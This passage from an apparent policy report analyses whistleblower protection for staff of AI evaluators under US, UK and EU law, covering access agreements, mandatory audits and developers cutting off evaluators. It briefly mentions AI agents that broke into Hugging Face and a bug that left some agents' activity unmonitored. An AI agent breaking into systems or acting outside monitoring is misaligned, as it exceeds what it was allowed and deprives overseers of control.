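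The exception for disclosures prohibited by law applies when staff of a government evaluator report to California's Attorney General, the EU's AI Office or the press. It does not apply to reports to the Office of Special Counsel, an inspector general or Congress, although separate conditions govern classified information given to Congress.

An employee of a government evaluator who confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to the Attorney General can reasonably argue that the Trade Secrets Act does not specifically prohibit the report. Section 1833(b) of title 18 gives such reports immunity from criminal and civil liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law". If the Trade Secrets Act is such a law, as its name suggests, the report is not a crime, and it would be odd for a court to treat it as specifically prohibited. The argument does not cover reports to a journalist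 or a foreign regulator, or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

### The plan for a government-wide NDA

In May 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment policy, proposed an NDA for new and existing government staff. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) describes the form as covering non-public, confidential or proprietary information that employees create or obtain through their duties. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Takes Aim at Press Leaks With NDAs for Federal Workers* (2026) reported that OPM's examples of leaks were news stories about draft regulations and discussions between agencies. But "proprietary" information would also include what developers show CAISI.

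OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that private companies routinely require confidentiality agreements and that the government should not have a lower standard. The comparison is awkward because legislators have spent the past two years trying to stop AI companies from silencing people with such agreements. It also does not account for the Trade Secrets Act, under which federal employees already face prison for some leaks.

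Nextgov's *OPM proposes requiring all feds to sign an NDA* (2026) reports that the draft NDA states that it does not conflict with the Whistleblower Protection Act and that employees may still go to Congress or an inspector general. OPM needed to include this for the NDA to be enforceable, because Congress has since 2012 barred agencies from enforcing NDAs that lack a statement preserving whistleblowers' rights. Under *MacLean*, even a regulation does not count as a "law" that prohibits a disclosure, so an NDA form, which ranks below a regulation, can't count as one either. A CAISI employee who signed the NDA would therefore keep all her statutory protection.

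She might not realize that. A statement that mentions Congress and inspectors general could leave her thinking she had no other options, and specialists whom GAO interviewed about private NDAs described the same kind of misunderstanding. Experts told Nextgov that the NDA, combined with OPM's new power to judge whether employees are suitable for federal work, would let officials purge people they considered disloyal. The Freedom of the Press Foundation predicted that the policy would "kneecap whistleblower protections". That overstates the legal effect, but it may prove right about how employees behave.

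People who leave CAISI would have more to worry about. Daniels (2026) reports in *Trump administration proposes governmentwide NDAs* that former employees who had signed would need an official's written permission to speak about confidential information. The Whistleblower Protection Act restrains personnel actions, which are little threat to someone who has already moved to a university or a private evaluator, but the government could still try to enforce the agreement against them. The NDA is directed at federal civilian employees, so CAISI's contractors would not sign it, though National Law Review, in *Governmentwide NDAs Proposed for Federal Employees* (2026), expects it to affect contractors that regularly exchange proprietary information with agencies.

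Comments closed on June 26. *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) reported that in September the administration was still weighing the plan, and there has been no sign since that it has taken effect. The bill, from Virginia Democrats, would let CAISI employees sue if they were disciplined for breaching the NDA, which would be useful if the board were again short of members. It would not help CAISI's contractors unless it covered more than federal employees. It too expires with this Congress on January 3.

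### A stronger law for CAISI's contractors

If CAISI hires a company to test a model, the company's staff rely on section 4712 of title 41, the law for federal contractors and grantees, rather than the Whistleblower Protection Act. Unlike that Act, section 4712 has no exception for disclosures that another law specifically prohibits, so in this respect the company's staff are better off than CAISI's own employees. But section 4712 protects reports only to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press.

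The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would improve their position. The Senate passed it without objection in May (text reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026), and the House passed its own version by voice vote on July 20 (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Both versions would replace the word "employee" with "protected individual", which includes the contractor or grantee itself as well as its staff.

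A self-employed tester hired by CAISI would then have protection as a contractor herself. Both versions would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to their contract, such as an order to falsify a test report the contract requires. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would prevent any "public or private agreement" from waiving these rights.

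The bill would also close section 4712's loophole for contractors that punish someone on a federal official's orders. No official would have the authority to ask for a reprisal, and the agency could propose disciplining an official who did. This would help evaluators because CAISI depends on developers' goodwill, and an official who wanted to placate a developer might otherwise press a testing firm to get rid of the person who complained.

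It is less clear what a testing firm would gain from section 4712 if CAISI itself dropped the firm in response to a report. The firm would be a protected individual, but most of the section's remedies are orders to contractors and grantees, and CAISI is neither.

The Senate version would cover contractors of the intelligence agencies, but FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that the House version would not. The difference matters to anyone who tests models for the National Security Agency, because section 4712 currently excludes the agency's contractors.

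The House took up the Senate's bill on November 30. Representative Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin, who moved it, said an inspector general had found that missing protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. He then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). The House passed an amended version two days later, so the bill must return to the Senate, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026). If the House substituted its July wording, which seems likely, senators must decide before January 3 whether to give up protection for intelligence contractors to get the rest of the bill.

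### Britain's single law for public and private staff

The whistleblower protections in Part IVA of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 cover both civil servants and private workers, so a tester at the UK AI Security Institute and a researcher at Apollo Research's London office start with the same rights. The act excludes people employed for the purposes of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Its definition of "worker" includes many people who are not employees, such as some freelancers, but an academic who works for an evaluator unpaid would have to rely on the protection that comes with her university job.

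A worker must reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. Deliberate concealment of any of these also qualifies. The act sets no minimum number of deaths, and the wrongdoer can be anyone. The wrongdoing can occur in any country and fall under any country's law, so a tester in London could report a suspected breach of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. This is valuable because Britain appears to have no comparable law for frontier developers.

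If the employer dismisses a staff member mainly because of a protected report, the dismissal is automatically unfair. She needs no minimum length of service, and her compensation is not capped. She can also ask an employment tribunal to keep her contract in force until the hearing, if she applies within seven days of losing her job. The act binds her employer and, for punishments short of dismissal, also her colleagues and the employer's agents. A developer that does not employ her has no duty to her under the act, though it would under the EU Directive.

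An evaluator's employee in London can report to her own employer. She can also report directly to another organization if she reasonably believes that the problem is mainly that organization's conduct or legal responsibility. She is therefore protected if she warns the developer about such a problem, whereas the AWPA would not protect her counterpart in California for doing so.

The act has a list of "prescribed persons" for reports to outside authorities. Most are regulators, and each covers its own subjects. None appears to have a general remit for AI. The UK AI Security Institute is not on the list, so a private evaluator's employee who reports a finding to it has not used this channel, even though she has gone to the government's main experts. The data protection regulator is listed for misuse of personal data. The Health and Safety Executive may be the closest fit for a biological danger,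 because its subjects include risks to the public from people's work. Members of Parliament are also listed, but only for subjects already assigned to another prescribed person.

The act also protects some reports to people who are not on the list, including journalists. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. Unless the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious, she must also have told her employer or a prescribed person first, or have had good reason to fear punishment or the loss of evidence. The report must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and a tribunal has to consider whether it broke a duty of confidentiality that her employer owed to someone else. An evaluator's access agreement therefore counts against an employee who reports, but it does not decide the case.

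Section 43J voids a gagging clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but only in agreements between a worker and her employer. It would void such a clause in her employment contract, but not the evaluator's promise to the developer. If the developer had made her sign an NDA directly, it could argue that section 43J did not apply to that either, and she would have to rely on the courts' willingness to let the public interest override a duty of confidence.

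### When the report is itself a crime

A British worker loses her protection if she commits an offence by making the disclosure. Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act, so a civil servant who reveals a company's confidential data does not usually lose her protection for that reason alone. She is at greater risk of losing it by committing an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989.

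That act makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to disclose information about defense, international relations or the work of the intelligence services without authority, if the disclosure is damaging. It also covers information whose release would be likely to lead to a crime, which could include a model's instructions for making a weapon. A private evaluator hired by the government for a test would be a contractor, so its staff could commit these offenses too.

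In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper, could not argue in his defense that his disclosures served the public interest. However, a developer's own test result does not obviously fall into any of the act's categories. It would be more likely to if the institute had combined it with an intelligence agency's assessment of who might use such a weapon.

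### The test case in Washington and London

Suppose the person who finds the omitted biological weapon test works for CAISI. The Whistleblower Protection Act should cover her report to her supervisor, provided the omission affects the government's interests.

Congress is probably her best next step. The Trade Secrets Act does not remove her protection if she goes there, and a committee can question the developer itself. The Office of Special Counsel can ask the Secretary of Commerce to investigate, but it has no authority over an AI company, and the Secretary heads the department she works for. The department's inspector general would be a better choice if CAISI's managers had decided to keep quiet to preserve their access to models, because she could then report an abuse of authority by officials, which is the kind of case the Whistleblower Protection Act was written for.

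If she went to California's Attorney General, she would depend on the untested argument about section 1833(b). If she revealed the result to a journalist, she would probably have no protection and might face prosecution.

A tester at the UK AI Security Institute could complain to her managers or directly to the developer. Beyond that, her options are worse than her American counterpart's, because no listed authority clearly deals with AI. She could try the Health and Safety Executive, and would be protected if she reasonably believed that the danger was within its remit, even if she was wrong. If she believed that her own managers were breaking the Civil Service Code by hiding the result, she could also complain to the Civil Service Commission, but it judges only officials, not developers.

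She may be safer than the American if she writes to California's Attorney General. She has already told her employer, a law enforcement agency is a sensible recipient for a suspected breach of that state's law, and no trade secrets statute bars the disclosure. A tribunal would weigh the institute's promise of confidentiality to the developer against the seriousness of a hidden biological danger. She would find a newspaper story harder to justify, particularly if it included technical details.

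If the omitted test drew on classified material, both testers would have fewer ways to report it. The CAISI tester could still use secure channels to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. The British tester would need to find an official authorized to receive the information, and that official might well be one of the managers she was complaining about.

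## Can the law stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by ending access?

American law mostly lets a developer stop working with an evaluator whose employee has reported the developer. The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids this kind of retaliation, though a court may struggle to make a developer restore access. An access agreement could protect the evaluator more than the law does, if the evaluator has enough bargaining power to get those terms. Laws that require outside audits would at least stop a developer from refusing all outside auditors, but the first such American law, in Illinois, lets each developer choose its auditor.

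### Punishment by a company that doesn't employ her

Suppose the employee in the test case has told California's Attorney General about the omitted biological weapon test. The developer lets her organization finish its current work but doesn't invite it to test the next model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's first on-site review at Anthropic as a one-off. Under that kind of arrangement, a developer can decline to offer another review without breaking a promise or giving a reason. Her organization hasn't punished her, so she has no claim against it either.

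The developer could also keep working with the evaluator but refuse to have the employee who made the report on the team. Charnock and colleagues list personnel vetting and terms for revoking access among the ordinary security measures in an access agreement, and a developer could use these to exclude one person. The evaluator might then move her to lesser work or dismiss her, much as Arthur Andersen took a partner off its Enron team. She could sue the evaluator under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The evaluator would answer that it had no work for someone the developer wouldn't admit, and a court would have to decide whether that reason was independent of her report.

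Of the laws described so far, only the EU Directive clearly gives her a remedy against the developer, because Article 19 binds business partners as well as employers. SB 53 binds developers but probably protects only their own staff. Section 1102.5, New York's section 740, Britain's Employment Rights Act and section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bind her employer, as does section 4712 if the employer is a federal contractor or grantee. The Whistleblower Protection Act binds federal agencies. The AWPA would bind whoever pays her. The amendments proposed in July 2026 would extend it to developers but do not list loss of access as a forbidden punishment.

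Two laws outside the usual whistleblower statutes might help. If the developer demanded her dismissal, she could try suing it for interfering with her employment. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed such claims over jobs that either side can end at any time, but only if the defendant did something independently wrongful. Pressing an employer to violate section 1102.5 might qualify, but quietly declining to renew access almost certainly would not.

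Section 1513(e) of title 18, a federal criminal law, forbids harming a person, including by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for giving a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. It applies to anyone, not only employers, so it could in theory cover a developer that cut off an evaluator's access. But only prosecutors can bring a case, and they would have to prove the developer's motive beyond reasonable doubt. A report to California's Attorney General would not count, because he is not a federal officer.

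Courts can decide why a business relationship ended. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a trash hauler who often criticized the county's commissioners. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government contracts in retaliation for their speech. A testing firm that CAISI dropped for speaking publicly could cite the case, but the First Amendment does not bind private developers.

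Even a judge who found retaliation would have trouble deciding what to order. Restoring access would force a company to keep showing secrets to an organization it distrusts, and the model might be obsolete by the time the court ruled. An unpaid evaluator has lost no fees, so its damages would be hard to calculate.

### Putting the protection in the access agreement

A contract can avoid some of these problems because the developer signs it and it can cover access directly. It also needs no new legislation. Charnock and colleagues discuss what such a contract should contain for "embedded assessments", in which evaluators have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually in its offices. They want evaluators' staff to be able to report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or the evaluator.

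They suggest a safe harbor clause, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also suggest clauses that would make exceptions to confidentiality for whistleblowing, protect against retaliation and preserve "any applicable whistleblowing rights".

For an evaluator's employee in California, the clause preserving her existing rights against the developer achieves little, because she has almost none. A promise not to sue would remove one threat but would not oblige the developer to keep working with her organization. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others that would also create a technical safe harbor, protecting testers from account suspension. That would help the unpaid academic, whose account is the only thing the developer can take away.

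The clause against retaliation matters most, and it would need careful drafting. The agreement could run for a fixed period, list the grounds on which the developer may end it early, and require written reasons. It could also set a sum for the developer to pay if it broke the clause, since actual losses would be hard to prove. If the agreement said that the clause was meant to benefit the evaluator's staff, a staff member might be able to enforce it herself.

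Charnock and colleagues expect such provisions to make agreements more complex and expensive for both sides to negotiate. A developer may want to be told of a disclosure and review it first, which could delay a report or discourage someone from making it. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that whistleblower protection could add to developers' legal risks, and that it may be hard to define what evaluators can report. They suggest contract templates to reduce the cost of negotiating access in general.

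A template would also help evaluators bargain with developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can therefore strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator that insists on protecting its staff risks losing the work to one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for favorable auditors, and these terms could include a ban on retaliation.

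The paper also proposes an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accounting firms that audit American public companies. Many of its authors work for organizations that test AI models or might audit developers, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation would address the problem of evaluators punishing their own employees to please a developer, which no access agreement can do.

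### Who controls the findings

An employee has less need to become a whistleblower if her organization can publish what it finds. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded assessments require evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or rewards that depend on the result. These conditions protect the independence of the findings, but none limits a developer's freedom to end access afterward.

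In practice, evaluators have had editorial control over their reports while developers have had broad powers to redact them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR did not need the four developers' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report*, but the report does not mark every place where it omits supporting context.

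Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower terms for the embedded evaluators he has promised to host. The company could redact commercially sensitive, legally privileged or security-sensitive information and other parties' secrets, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. In the test case, the developer would probably call the omitted result security-sensitive. It could reasonably redact how the model helped with a weapon, but redacting the fact that its safety summary left out a test would be harder to justify.

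Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators and developers agree in advance on where to take unresolved problems. The evaluator would first tell a senior employee responsible for safety, then the developer's board or another oversight body. In the most serious cases, such as a possible violation of law, it could send a largely unredacted report to the government. In the test case, her supervisor has already raised the omission with the developer without resolving it, so under such an agreement the organization could go to the authorities in its own name. She would not have to risk her job, and the developer would have agreed to the procedure.

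But Charnock and colleagues treat reports to government as a later addition, because developers might not agree to them while assessments are voluntary. Even the earlier steps are new. During METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR's researcher found a bug that left some AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

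### What an evaluator can promise its staff

An evaluator can adopt a whistleblowing policy without a developer's permission. American charities must state on their annual tax return, Form 990, whether they have a written policy, although tax law does not require them to have one. The form's instructions describe a policy that encourages people to report illegal practices or violations of the organization's own policies, and protects them from retaliation. A nonprofit could therefore truthfully answer "yes" if its policy was written to deal with stolen donations or falsified expenses, but that policy might not help an employee worried about a developer.

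A policy for evaluators' staff should expressly cover wrongdoing and danger at the companies they test. It should name someone to receive reports who isn't responsible for keeping developers happy, such as an outside board member. It should also promise that nobody will suffer at work because a developer reduced or ended access in response to a report. That last promise is the hardest for a small organization to keep, especially if most of its work depends on one company.

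### Audits that a developer must accept

Developers currently decide for themselves when to use outside assessors. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how its members use such assessments "where appropriate". California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties but not to hire any, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

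Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The companies it covers include Anthropic and OpenAI (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill from June, would also require audits.

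The table compares that draft with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, using the bill as the state Senate passed it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year, from 2028 | Every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the results | The auditor needs a license from CAISI and must show that it is independent of the AI industry |
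| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | CAISI, directly from the auditor |
| Auditor's duty to warn the government | None | Within seven days, in certain urgent cases |

In both schemes, the auditor would check whether the developer had accurately reported its risk assessment results. An auditor with the unredacted results might notice that the biological weapon test was missing even if nobody had reported the omission. A developer could no longer hide an omission just by ending one evaluator's access.

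Illinois gives the developer 30 days to publish the audit report and lets it make redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, though the developer must keep it. The Illinois law creates a new group of potential whistleblowers, because the auditor's staff would be among the few people who knew if a developer redacted a damaging finding on a flimsy pretext.

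The Senate's version does little to protect auditors. It copies SB 53's definition of a "covered employee" and its rules about workplace notices, so, like SB 53, it probably protects only the developer's own staff. Even if the definition extended to outside staff, it might not cover an auditor whose job is to check compliance rather than deal with safety risks. The audit report must also list the people who worked on it, so if someone talked, the developer would have only a few people to suspect.

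The Illinois law also has weaker enforcement than California's. Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while the Illinois act expressly creates no private right to sue. The Senate's version also sets no fine for retaliation. An auditor's employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which restrains her employer but not the developer.

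The federal draft would give the auditor itself more power to speak. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the auditor would have to tell CAISI within seven days. If it determined that a developer's violation of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the US Attorney General, also within seven days. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The draft also protects auditors from lawsuits, but only those over losses from a catastrophe, so it would not stop a developer from suing over a breach of confidentiality.

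The U.S. House text would also protect auditors' staff better than the official summary suggests. Section 113 binds any employer engaged in commerce that pays the person, not only "AI companies", so it should cover auditors and nonprofit evaluators. It protects reports of any federal violation related to AI. It also protects the kinds of disclosures listed in the law for federal employees, which include substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The evaluator's employee in the test case could therefore report the danger without showing a violation.

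The same borrowed rules protect someone who refuses an order to break the law. The draft forbids auditors to knowingly leave material information out of a report, so an employee could refuse an order to do so and still be protected. Reporting to CAISI would also become safer, because CAISI would look much more like a regulator once it licensed auditors and issued regulations. But section 113 still gives the employee rights only against the organization that pays her.

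### If the developer can hire someone else

Under both schemes the developer must hire an auditor, but it does not have to hire the same one again. If an auditor's employee reported a problem, the developer could give next year's work to another firm. The new auditor would have the same right to see everything, so switching would gain the developer little if all auditors were equally strict. But if some were more lenient, the threat of losing the contract would give every auditor a reason to keep its staff quiet. Neither scheme gives a nonprofit like METR, which takes no payment from developers, any right to continue its voluntary work.

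The federal draft would limit this somewhat by letting CAISI order an extra audit to check earlier findings and revoke the license of an auditor that had lost its independence. Licensing would keep out the worst auditors, but a developer could still pick the most accommodating of the rest.

Financial auditing offers two stronger rules. An American public company that changes its auditor must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose recent disagreements over accounting, and the former auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. EU law allows a company to dismiss its financial auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a difference of opinion about accounting treatment. Legislators could adapt both rules for AI. The EU rule would come closest to a ban on punishing an evaluator by ending its work, though it would need to cover a refusal to renew as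 well as a dismissal.

A regulator could also assign auditors to developers, so that developers could not choose their own. Money would be less of a problem if developers paid into a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start one. Since the Forum's members are the developers, somebody else would need to decide who got the money. A fund would not give evaluators access, which for many of them is scarcer than money.

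### Would developers share less?

The main objection to wider protection is that developers would respond by showing evaluators less. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the prospect of reports to government may make developers less willing to take part. This is plausible while access is voluntary, because a cautious company can refuse it with few consequences. Such a company might also admit only evaluators it expected to be discreet, which would be worse for the public than a small reduction in access for all evaluators.

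The objection is much weaker when the law requires an audit, because the developer can't refuse one. The developer could still make the auditor's work harder. The Illinois bill lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and insist that auditors read documents on the premises, and a developer that feared whistleblowers might use all of these powers.

This argument is about incentives, and Charnock and colleagues offer no data to support it. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which suggests that developers see benefits in outside scrutiny. But these promises come from American companies whose evaluators have few rights against them, so they are little evidence of how a developer would behave if its evaluators were well protected.

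A better test would compare access before and after a change in the law. Since August 2, 2026, the EU Directive has covered reports about the AI Act, so researchers could check whether developers have become less willing to work with evaluators in the EU than in the US. They would need to know how many requests for access each developer received, which ones it refused, how long access lasted and how much the evaluator could see. If access fell only for EU evaluators, that would support the objection.

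The comparison would be imperfect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators, which could increase access in Europe and hide any deterrent effect. The Hugging Face break-in also increased pressure for outside scrutiny that summer. With so few developers and evaluators, one company's policy change could determine the result. Confidential interviews with evaluators' staff would help, particularly if they covered findings the staff had withheld for fear of losing access.

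Outsiders can't do most of this research while access agreements stay secret. California could collect the basic facts through its new registry of evaluators by requiring developers and evaluators to record when access began, when it ended and why.
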